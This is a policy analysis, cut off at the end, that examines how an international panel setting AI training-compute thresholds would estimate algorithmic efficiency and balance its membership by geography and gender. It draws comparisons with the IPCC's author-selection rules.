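# Geographic and gender balance on an expert panel for AI compute limits

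## What a compute panel must estimate, and what balance rules ask

A compute panel would be an international body of experts that advises governments on limiting the computing power developers may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. No such panel exists. The idea comes from treaty proposals that would restrict or ban training above a set amount of computation, and would need someone to lower that amount as training methods improve.

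Governments usually care who sits on the international scientific bodies they create. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, considers geography and gender when it selects authors, and a compute panel would face pressure to do the same. But the people who can estimate AI compute work mostly in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. How a balance requirement would help or hinder the panel depends on the work it has to do.

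### Why a fixed threshold loosens

Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

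A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or training is forbidden. Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They use compute as a proxy for capability because a developer can estimate the FLOP of a planned run in advance.

As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less training compute each year to reach a given level of performance. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives an example in which efficiency improves about 3x a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Cheaper chips do not have this effect, because they lower the price of a FLOP but not the number of FLOPs required.

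### Who would change the number

Two recent drafts would have technical bodies set the compute threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it. Developers of models above the threshold would face audits, and states would have to pause a model's development if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

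The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. A Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to these numbers, and its director-general could impose an urgent change immediately. After thirty days, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, each with a veto.

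An earlier draft treaty, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves the decision with governments, which would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a threshold that starts at 10^21 FLOP. Once a year may be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who want revisions as often as every couple of months.

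None of this yet sets up a panel with a balance rule. The article of the MIRI draft that creates the Technical Body does not mention the nationality or gender of its staff. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, membership would be determined by which countries have an institute. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues counted institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but found no official national one in China.

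### One threshold, one year later

Suppose the compute needed for a given performance halves every *h* months. To stay as strict as it was on the day of signing, a threshold T must fall after *m* months to

T × 2^(−m/h)

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. Starting from that level, the threshold after one year should be about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP if *h* is 14 months, 3.5 × 10^24 if it is 8 months, and 1.9 × 10^24 if it is 5 months. The highest of these thresholds is about three times the lowest, and the gap grows to a factor of 25 if the error goes uncorrected for three years.

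Those halving times come from the standard study of the question, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), by a team led from the research institute Epoch AI. The team gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its size and the amount of training text increase, and in which each year's better methods have the same effect as increasing both. In their preferred equation, the compute needed for a set performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

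Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes one equation is correct. The team tried around 90 versions, and when they pooled the ten that predicted best, the median hardly moved (7.8 months) but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. At the fast end, the 10^25 threshold would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 within a year. The study also leaves out gains made after the main training run, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, and a panel would have to decide whether to count those gains.

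### Newer estimates have widened the range

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then modelled capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that comes to about 6x a year. The range runs from 1x to 50x.

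Much of that width comes from k, which the team could estimate from only three model families, all from Meta. The original LLaMA models imply 5x a year, LLaMA 2 implies 4x, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x. The team distrusted the last figure but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. A panel would face the same choice. After one year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 2 × 10^24 at the original LLaMA rate, 2.5 × 10^24 at the LLaMA 2 rate, and 5 × 10^23 at the LLaMA 3.1 rate.

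*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a mostly MIT paper that has since been revised, gives a lower estimate of about 2.1x a year between 2012 and 2023. The team reran older and newer methods in small experiments and extrapolated to larger scales. Most of the gain came from methods that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

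The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the reference model. As "mixture-of-experts" transformers, in which only part of the network works on each input, are made larger, their efficiency advantage over the older design that transformers replaced grows about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. A treaty would therefore have to name its reference model before anyone could compute the threshold. The results also imply that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress, so a panel that projected the pre-treaty trend forward could tighten the limits too fast. However, the experiments were small and cover methods only up to 2023.

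MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, is at the other extreme. For each capability level, it tracks the least compute any model has used so far to reach that level. A weighted average of these trends gives about 60x a year, and the median is 16x. This may well be the right measure for a treaty, since the concern is the route to a forbidden capability that needs the least compute. MIRI's draft agreement from a month earlier used 3x.

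| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^25 FLOP threshold after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 8-month halving | 2.8x | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central | 6x | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 1.7 × 10^23 |

The middle of this range has the most support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2x to 6x a year, and a forum post revised in February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three sources that give halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a tenfold or greater fall each year, and warns that changing the assumptions can move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

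What drives the gains is also unsettled. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), an experiment comparing old and new model designs and training text traced much of the improvement to the text. If that holds up, a panel needs people who know how developers filter data as well as people who know model design.

A panel would also have to notice when the pace of capability gains changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested a method for this on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where the pace had not changed. A director-general using the emergency power in the MIRI draft would be acting on signals about this reliable.

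### Balance rules and what they trade

So the panel's number would depend heavily on judgement, and who is harmed by an error would depend on its direction. If the panel assumes a 14-month halving time and the true figure is 5, developers may lawfully train with almost three times the compute that the treaty intended, and everyone bears the risk. If the panel assumes 5 months and the true figure is 14, developers lose about two-thirds of the compute they should have had, and the few countries that host them bear the loss.

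This is why governments would care who made the judgement. Political acceptance means their willingness to treat a panel's findings as a fair basis for decisions. Technical depth means a panel's ability to produce, check and challenge estimates itself, not just summarise other people's. A panel with technical depth could rerun the LLaMA calculation and defend its choice, instead of only reporting that the published figures differ.

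A balance rule is any selection rule about members' geography or gender, and it can take three forms:

- **An aim.** Selectors try for a spread of members, and a panel that falls short breaks no rule.
- **A minimum share.** Some group must fill at least a stated part of the seats, for example 40% for women or half for developing countries.
- **A maximum per country, or nationality cap.** No more than a stated number of members may be citizens of the same state.

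On a ten-member panel, a binding cap of two members per nationality guarantees at least five nationalities, but all the members could still come from rich countries. A binding minimum share for developing countries prevents that, but citizens of a single country could fill it, and UN practice usually counts China, already a centre of expertise, as developing. The nationality cap is also based on citizenship, not workplace, so an Indian citizen at a Californian laboratory counts towards India. Gender balance needs a separate rule, because neither of these addresses it.

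The best-known statement of the tension between representation and scientific consensus comes from Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The first author is Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, not the Anson Ho of the efficiency studies. They consider a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled partly on the IPCC, that would build expert consensus on the technology's opportunities and risks. Ideally, they write, its main decision-making bodies would have broad geographic representation and scientific experts would predominate in its working groups. But because the subject is so uncertain and contested, representation "may trade off against" the commission's ability to overcome the scientific challenges and reach meaningful consensus. If states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, they write that AI lacks a discipline as robust as climate science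 to buffer the work against political interests. They suspect that the pace of change may call for nimbler and less authoritative advisory panels.

They offer this as a possibility and cite no case in which representation damaged a consensus. Their two-level arrangement is sensible, but it fits a compute panel less well than a general commission. Working groups make the decisions that move the threshold, such as which models to keep in the sample and which reference model to use. If only the top level is broadly representative, most governments would be approving a number that nobody they trust had checked.

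The small literature makes this harder. The IPCC assessment that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues use for comparison had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The efficiency estimates above come from a handful of papers with overlapping authors. Anson Ho led two of them, and Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both the 2024 study and the later paper that lowers its figure.

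## Where expertise in AI compute and efficiency sits

Few people forecast AI compute, so the same names keep recurring. The work involves estimating past and future training compute, chip supply, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The expert pool is everyone who can make these estimates or check them independently. The common assumption that these people work in the United States, China and the United Kingdom is roughly right for published work, but the US is far ahead of the other two, and English-language sources cover Chinese experts poorly.

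### Who does compute forecasting

The most widely used numbers come from Epoch AI, a US non-profit. In 2025 it published over a hundred outputs and raised over ten million dollars, according to its annual review (Epoch AI, 2026). That budget is small for the AI industry but probably large for this field. Epoch also keeps the list of "notable" AI models from which most other bodies take their counts.

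Several universities have groups working on AI compute and efficiency, including Neil Thompson's at MIT. Konstantin Pilz at Georgetown led *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which presents the main public dataset on where large AI clusters are. Policy institutes do much of the remaining research. MIRI's staff produced the 60x estimate and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), on how much computing power it takes to invent better methods. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds.

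Commercial analysts such as SemiAnalysis track chips and data centres for paying clients. Pilz and colleagues could not use SemiAnalysis's data-centre model because the firm does not make it available for public analysis.

Government AI institutes mostly test models rather than forecast compute. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of 15 external experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to advise on the EU threshold. Four of them wrote the compute study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). Two of the four were Lennart Heim, a co-author of the cluster dataset, and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director.

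Staff at AI companies know the most about compute and efficiency, but they publish less about it than other experts do. Erben and colleagues wrote that, among the developers of the new reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

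DeepSeek and the paper *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) are both evidence of expertise in China. The paper's team, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest, found that capability per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model) doubled about every three and a half months. This measure is related to algorithmic efficiency, but uses model size in place of training compute.

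Chinese state bodies also produce estimates. In *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 刘 (2026) covered an estimate by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, working with Peking University, that leading Chinese models were on average 30.4% more compute-efficient than leading American ones. The institute divided each model's score on an intelligence index by its training compute. This ratio favors small training runs because capability rises with roughly the logarithm of compute. A developer who cuts compute tenfold loses some capability, but the ratio still goes up. A panel that wanted to use the figure would have to rework it, and would need members who could read the Chinese original and talk to the people who produced it.

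### A count of twelve works

To test the assumption about location, this count covers twelve works from 2024 and 2025 that either estimate training compute, chip stocks or efficiency, or explain how to set, measure or verify a limit on AI development. It includes only each work's first two authors, so that papers with many authors don't dominate. Each author is counted under the country of the institution they worked for at the time.

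| Work | Institutions | US | China | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Epoch AI | 2 | | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Epoch AI | 2 | | |
| Gundlach and colleagues | MIT | 2 | | |
| Pilz and colleagues | Georgetown, Epoch AI | 2 | | |
| MIRI's 60x estimate | MIRI | 1 | | |
| *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* | MIRI | 1 | | |
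| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | MIRI | 2 | | |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | MIRI | 2 | | |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Tsinghua, ModelBest | | 2 | |
| Erben and colleagues | | | | 2 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | | | | 2 |
| Scholefield and colleagues | | | | 2 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **2** | **6** |

Six of the 22 places belong to authors whose country of work is uncertain. The US share is 64% if all six work elsewhere and 91% if all six work in the US. Four of the twelve works come from MIRI, which has a strong view on what treaties should do. Without those four, the US has at least 8 of the remaining 16 places.

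The places are more concentrated by organisation than by country. Eleven people fill the fourteen American places, and they worked at Epoch AI, MIT, Georgetown and MIRI.

No lead author in the table has a confirmed British institution, which is odd because Britain is widely named as a centre. British institutions appear further down the author lists. Two co-authors on the capability-scale study by Ho, Denain and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Heim listed both Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, on the cluster paper. The British experts therefore seem to be part of an American-led network, so a panel with an American member might not gain much independence by adding a British one. The Netherlands is also represented, since Otto Barten, the third author of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, runs a Dutch non-profit.

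The sample misses a lot:

- Company staff and commercial analysts, who publish little. Including them would probably raise the American share further.
- Chinese-language work. This pushes the other way, and nobody can say how far without a proper search in Chinese.
- Everything from 2026, including several papers on checking compute that come up below.
- Remote workers. Epoch AI counts as American, but some of its staff live elsewhere.

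Nationality is even harder to establish, because none of the twelve works gives it and guessing from names would be worthless. A nationality cap might be easier to satisfy than the table suggests, because some of the people in American offices hold other passports. For example, the UN's scientific panel on AI lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, although she works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania. Governments might not, however, accept such people as representing those other countries.

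### Whose numbers everyone else uses

Authorship is one measure of concentration. Another is to take documents that use compute figures and ask where the figures came from.

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its chart of training compute from Epoch AI.
- Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts models from Epoch's list.
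- The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) takes its model counts from Stanford, and so from Epoch, and its figures on computing clusters from Pilz and colleagues.
- *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, takes its efficiency estimates from two works by Ho and one by Scher.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Ho and colleagues on why fixed thresholds go out of date. It also points out that the EU's power to revise its threshold leaves open how an expert panel would choose the new one.

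Five documents, one of them from a UN panel with members from dozens of countries, trace back to Epoch AI, its collaborators and MIRI. A compute panel could be balanced by nationality and still get all its inputs from a couple of offices in the United States. A rule about sources, such as requiring two estimates from teams with no shared authors, might prevent this, but the usual balance rules would not.

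There is some evidence that such dependence builds up because officials seem to return to scientists they know. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) linked 230,737 papers to the documents of intergovernmental organisations that cited them between 2015 and 2023. These organisations cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015, but the chance rose above 10% when at least one author already had eight or more papers cited in this way. In climate modelling, policy documents cited 50.1% of papers by the most policy-cited scientists, compared with 28.1% of paired papers by others on nearly identical subjects.

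The same study is evidence against the idea that AI is unusually concentrated. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the scientists cited in policy documents (258 people) accounted for 30% of the cited work. In data science and AI, 3.5% accounted for the same share, and the leading authors formed no clear core of collaborators. But that category covers all of data science, and the study's data end in 2023, before most of the work on compute thresholds. Most likely, AI expertise in general is spread quite widely, and compute forecasting is a small, concentrated part of it.

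### Why chips are a poor map of expertise

In March 2025, the US hosted about 75% of the computing power in the 500 or so largest known AI clusters, and China about 15%, according to Pilz and colleagues. They built their dataset from company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers and web searches. It covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, though they believe the split between countries is broadly representative. They also warn that country shares may change dramatically as the industry grows.

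The other standard figure is the number of notable AI models each country produces. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 and Chinese ones 35, according to the current version of the Stanford HAI chapter. The rest of the world produced 13, according to the United Nations report. An earlier version of the Stanford chapter listed 50 and 30, because Epoch keeps adding models to the list. Epoch picks the models by hand for being advanced, historically important or widely cited, so the list is not a census. A model also counts for every country where one of its authors has an institution, so it can be counted more than once.

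These numbers say who can train large models. They say much less about who can estimate and check compute, for several reasons.

The chips are not necessarily where their users are. Pilz and colleagues note that customers can use many of the systems remotely through cloud services, so a firm in another country may be using a cluster in Texas.

Making chips also takes different expertise from forecasting with them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, which Stanford HAI treats as a weak point in the supply chain, but the table shows no authors working in Taiwan. Britain, by contrast, supplied co-authors to two of the twelve works, although Pilz and colleagues describe its role in AI supercomputers as marginal and it had only one notable model in the earlier Stanford count.

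A shortage of chips can even build expertise in efficiency. On Epoch AI's capability index, in data that include OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The fivefold gap in computing power would suggest a delay of about 21 months, at the nine-month doubling time that Pilz and colleagues found for the largest clusters. This estimate is crude, because it applies a trend for single clusters to national totals, and Chinese firms can also rent chips abroad. Still, the shorter delay fits the view that Chinese laboratories know a lot about getting more out of less compute, which is knowledge a panel would need when it lowers a threshold.

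### Women in AI research

The best recent data on gender are in the Stanford chapter, which uses the firm Zeki's commercial database of AI authors and inventors. The data cover 21 countries from 2010 to 2025 and exclude China.

Women made up about 28% of authors and inventors in the US, 27% in the UK and 28% in India in 2025. Among the 21 countries, the share was highest in Saudi Arabia, at 32.3%, followed by Australia and Canada at about 30%. It was about 22% in Germany, and more than 80% were men in Brazil, South Korea and Japan. The ratio has been flat since 2010 in almost every country, even though the field has grown.

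No comparable figure on gender seems to exist for compute forecasting. So few people work in the field that someone could produce one by asking them, but inferring gender from first names would add errors to an already tiny sample.

If the subfield resembles American AI research as a whole, selectors who ignored gender would fill a little over a quarter of the seats with women on average, well short of the typical 40% minimum. They could close the gap by searching harder, since a single panel needs only a handful of people. Combining requirements is harder, because each extra condition (being a woman, coming from a developing country, being able to rerun an efficiency estimate) shrinks a list that starts with perhaps a few dozen names.

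### Three skills with different geographies

"Expertise in compute" covers at least three abilities: estimating from inside knowledge, estimating from public data, and auditing other people's figures. A panel needs all of them, and some are scarcer than others.

A developer's own staff can read a run's compute from its logs. They also know which methods worked, which is getting harder for outsiders to learn. In the earlier version of the Stanford count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

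Access to large computing clusters, as well as secrecy, affects where this expertise sits. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that stayed the same at every scale. Together, these gains were less than 10x, or roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Researchers without a large cluster cannot easily detect or measure the gains that grow with scale.

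Expertise in AI compute and efficiency is very scarce outside the US and China. Private firms made about 91% of notable models in 2025, and only 13 models of any kind came from other countries. In an earlier count, South Korea had five, while Canada, France and the UK had one each. The UK is a partial exception because of Google DeepMind. Courses would do little to help, because people gain this expertise by working on large training runs.

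**Estimating from public data.** Outsiders have two main ways to work out training compute, both described by Erben and colleagues. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed in actual use, and by the training time. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 40% of full speed:

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

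That is just over the EU's threshold. At 30% utilisation, the same run comes to 7.8 × 10^24, which is below it. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation figure, and their guess can determine whether the run appears to exceed the threshold.

The parameter method needs no information about chips. For a standard transformer, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

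6 × 1.2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

Companies have stopped publishing parameter counts, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) offers a way to estimate them. The idea is that a model cannot compress facts beyond a certain point, so its score on a quiz of obscure facts indicates its size. Across 100 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points to the score, and size explained about 82% of the variation in scores. Anyone with ordinary access to a closed model can give it the quiz.

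The method also produced results that challenge the Tsinghua team's claim that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If that were true of every kind of task, quiz scores at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither side disputes that models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, so the disagreement is about which tasks the "law" covers. A panel would have to settle arguments like this one whenever it chose which tests to rely on.

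Estimating efficiency from public data is harder than estimating compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked their main result by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median around 10x, and the team called the method quite unreliable.

Even so, none of this work requires living near a data centre, because it relies on company announcements, published papers and test scores. The wider supply of AI researchers is also much less American than the table of twelve works. Zeki's database has 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the US, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the UK and 31,450 in Canada. The US has about 42% of the people in the 21 countries listed, and about half work outside both the US and the UK. Countries outside those two seem to lack organisations that pay people to do this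 work full time. That would cost less to fix than a shortage of talent, which suggests that funding two or three estimation teams in other countries would widen the expert pool faster than any selection rule.

**Auditing.** An auditor checks whether a developer's declared figure is true and whether the developer has left anything out. The simplest check compares the results of the two methods above. If the chip records imply 10^25 FLOP and the model's size and training text imply 3 × 10^25, the gap needs an explanation. Erben and colleagues propose such cross-checks for declared runs. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters to find undeclared runs.

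A competent auditor must also know the ways around a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a list from Pistillo and Villalobos of four techniques that can yield a frontier-level model while the developer stays under the limit:

- fine-tuning a smaller existing model;
- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding a model that is already trained;
- spending far more compute when the model answers questions, which existing compute thresholds do not count at all.

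This skill is scarce everywhere, including in the three countries. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported training compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant runs. Few people can therefore have experience with such audits. The United Nations report makes the broader point that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

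Demand for checks will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A treaty with a lower threshold would need even more checks.

Auditing may nevertheless be the easiest skill for countries outside the current centres to build, because it depends more on access to records, which a treaty can grant, than on years inside a frontier laboratory. The established centres also have a smaller lead in auditing. Erben and colleagues argue that outside experts can verify a compute figure, and that third parties such as cloud companies might be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information. An auditor from a country with no large developers also has less reason to distort the result, which matters to every government that has to rely on it.

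## How the IPCC selects its authors

The IPCC adopted the current wording of its balance rule in 2011 and has since used it to fill well over a thousand seats. It is the obvious model for a compute panel, but its authors do a different job. They are unpaid, and they assess what others have published instead of doing research for the panel. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting emissions. Coordinating Lead Authors run each chapter, Lead Authors draft parts of it, and Review Editors check that the team deals properly with reviewers' comments. A compute panel would have to produce numbers as well as judge them, so the IPCC is better evidence about political acceptance than about technical depth.

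### From nomination to invitation

Before anyone is nominated, the IPCC's 195 member states, meeting as "the Panel", agree the outline of each report, which determines the topics that need experts. The secretariat then sends a call for nominations to each government's focal point, often an office in the environment ministry, and to observer organisations, which the IPCC admits to its meetings without a vote. Scientists apply to a focal point or an observer organisation, which decides whom to nominate.

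National focal points handle applications differently. According to Standring's *Participant Diversity*, some forward every application, while others run their own national selection, where rival institutes may compete to be the recognised authority on climate. Officials may also consider whether a candidate is likely to agree with government policy, though the research Standring cites for this was on the UN's biodiversity panel. The British focal point reviews applications against set criteria before nominating anyone, according to the government guidance *Contributing to the IPCC*. The IPCC's statistics leave out applicants who were not nominated, so it is hard to tell how much national screening shapes the final teams.

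The Bureau, the scientists whom governments elect to lead the panel and its working groups, then chooses among the nominees. The IPCC tells applicants that each Bureau member gives first and second preferences. A Technical Support Unit, the staff office that serves a working group, uses these to draft a list that takes account of expertise and balance. The Bureau comments on the draft, approves the final list and reports to the Panel, and the secretariat sends the invitations.

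Selectors may also pick people who were not nominated but whose publications they know. Standring reports that support units and observer organisations help fill gaps in chapter teams, typically with women and with experts from the global South (roughly Africa, Latin America, and Asia apart from Japan).

It is still unclear who selects the authors. Under the 2011 procedures, the Bureau of each working group does so, but under its own terms of reference (IPCC, 2018), the full Bureau is to "develop and agree the list of authors". The IPCC's chair said that this has caused genuine confusion in the current cycle, according to a review paper for the Panel's March 2026 session (IPCC, 2026). Another Bureau member, Malak Nory, saw no contradiction, saying that the working group selects the authors and the full Bureau reviews and agrees the list. Her reading is sensible, but the IPCC hopes its selections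 will settle arguments, so it should not leave the point open.

The same paper records a dispute about conflicts of interest. Some Bureau members want nominees to declare their interests when nominated, because finding a conflict after the teams are complete upsets a balance that took a lot of work to reach. Saudi Arabia and several other members object that there are thousands of nominees, that the forms would put off experts from developing countries, and that selectors might reject people for the sector they work in rather than on merit. The problem would be worse for a compute panel, since the people who know most about training runs work for the companies that a threshold would bind.

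### Three aims, a floor and a duty to report

Under the procedures that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, the team that writes a chapter, or a whole report or summary, "shall aim to reflect" four things:

- expertise, meaning the spread of knowledge and opinion across the natural sciences, technology and the social sciences;
- geography, with an appropriate share of experts from developing countries, developed countries and "countries with economies in transition" (mostly former communist states);
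- a mixture of people with and without previous IPCC experience;
- gender balance.

The IPCC's selection rule treats expertise, previous experience, gender and geography as aims. It sets a number only for geography: "there should be at least one and normally two or more from developing countries". It has no minimum for women and no nationality cap.

The IPCC's minimum number of developing-country authors per chapter is very low. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Working Group I chapter in the sixth assessment had two or three Coordinating Lead Authors and twelve to fifteen Lead Authors. One author from a developing country would be 6% or 7% of such a team, and two would be 11% to 14%. Developing and transition countries now supply about half of all IPCC authors, so the minimum can hardly explain their share.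 It might still ensure some representation in an occasional chapter in a specialised field.

The rule's firmest requirement is that the Bureau "will report" to the Panel on the selection and on how far it achieved the aims. The procedures set no penalty for missing the aims, but the Bureau has to account for the result to the governments.

In chapters about a particular region, the IPCC should make every effort to include experts from that region, but it should also bring in outsiders who can make an essential contribution. Lead Authors do not have to apply any balance criteria when they enlist Contributing Authors, who supply text, data or figures. When a Bureau member asked in 2026 how to ensure regional representation among Contributing Authors, the chair proposed no change.

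### How the rule came about

In the IPCC's first assessment, which ran from 1988 to 1990, only 10% of authors worked at institutions in the global South and only 8% were women. These figures come from *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team* (Tandon, 2025), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Developing countries complained about their small part in the assessment. Standring cites later research in which participants from the South objected to what they saw as a Western view of science and of the climate problem.

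The Panel adopted written general principles in 1991 and procedures for preparing reports in 1999, then amended those procedures in 2003, 2008 and 2011. The minimum for developing countries seems to have been a response to the complaints, though the IPCC's own chronology doesn't include the reasons for decisions. The 2011 revision had a different cause. After the press reported errors in the fourth assessment, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the Panel and made recommendations that covered the criteria and process for choosing authors.

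The text of the rule may also have mattered less than the politics around it. Standring attributes the growth in southern authors since 1990 to several factors, including lobbying by Brazil, China and India and the rapid growth of research in such countries, partly with the IPCC's help. Developing countries could supply more authors because they had more climate scientists to nominate. A balance rule alone would not create a similar supply of compute forecasters.

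### The seventh assessment in numbers

In August 2025 the IPCC (2025) announced the 664 experts who will write its seventh assessment, due by 2029. It chose them from 3,771 nominees, and they come from 111 countries. The next table compares this group with those for earlier assessments. The nominee figures for the fifth and sixth assessments come from Standring, and the share of women in the fifth comes from Carbon Brief.

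| | First | Fifth | Sixth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees | | 3,598 | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Selected | | 831 | 721 | 664 |
| Nominees per seat | | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Women | 8% | 21% | 33% | 46% |
| From developing or transition countries | | | 44% | 51% |
| Working at institutions in the global South | 10% | | 38% | 42% |

Between the sixth and seventh assessments, the number of nominees rose by about a third while the number of seats fell by 8%, so the selectors had more room to balance the teams.

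The IPCC's *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (2026) reports that women are 43% of Working Group I, 51.8% of Working Group II and 41.6% of Working Group III. It also reports that Europe has 29.1% of the authors, Asia 18.2%, North and Central America with the Caribbean 16.0%, Africa 15.7%, the South-West Pacific 11.1% and South America 9.9%.

The IPCC has published two figures for women's share of sixth-assessment authors, 44% in the progress report and 33% in the August 2025 announcement. The higher figure, which would mean almost no change since, is almost certainly an error. The announcement gives 44% as the share of sixth-assessment authors from developing and transition countries, in the same sentence as the 33%. Carbon Brief also found 33% when it counted the 721 authors, with 27% in Working Group I, 41% in Working Group II and 31% in Working Group III.

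The true rise in the share of women is therefore 13 percentage points in one cycle, and the share rose in every working group. Working Group I is the most relevant to a compute panel because it began with about the same share of women (27%) as American AI research has now (28%) and reached 43% without a numerical quota.

The wording of the gender criterion was the same in both cycles, so something else must have changed. In 2020 the Panel adopted a gender policy and set up a Gender Action Team to carry it out. For the seventh assessment, this team reviewed statistics on the proposed authors before the lists went to the Bureau, early enough to comment (IPCC 2025). This monitoring is a plausible cause, as is the larger pool. The announcement doesn't give the share of women among the nominees, which would help to separate the two causes.

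### Citizenship and workplace

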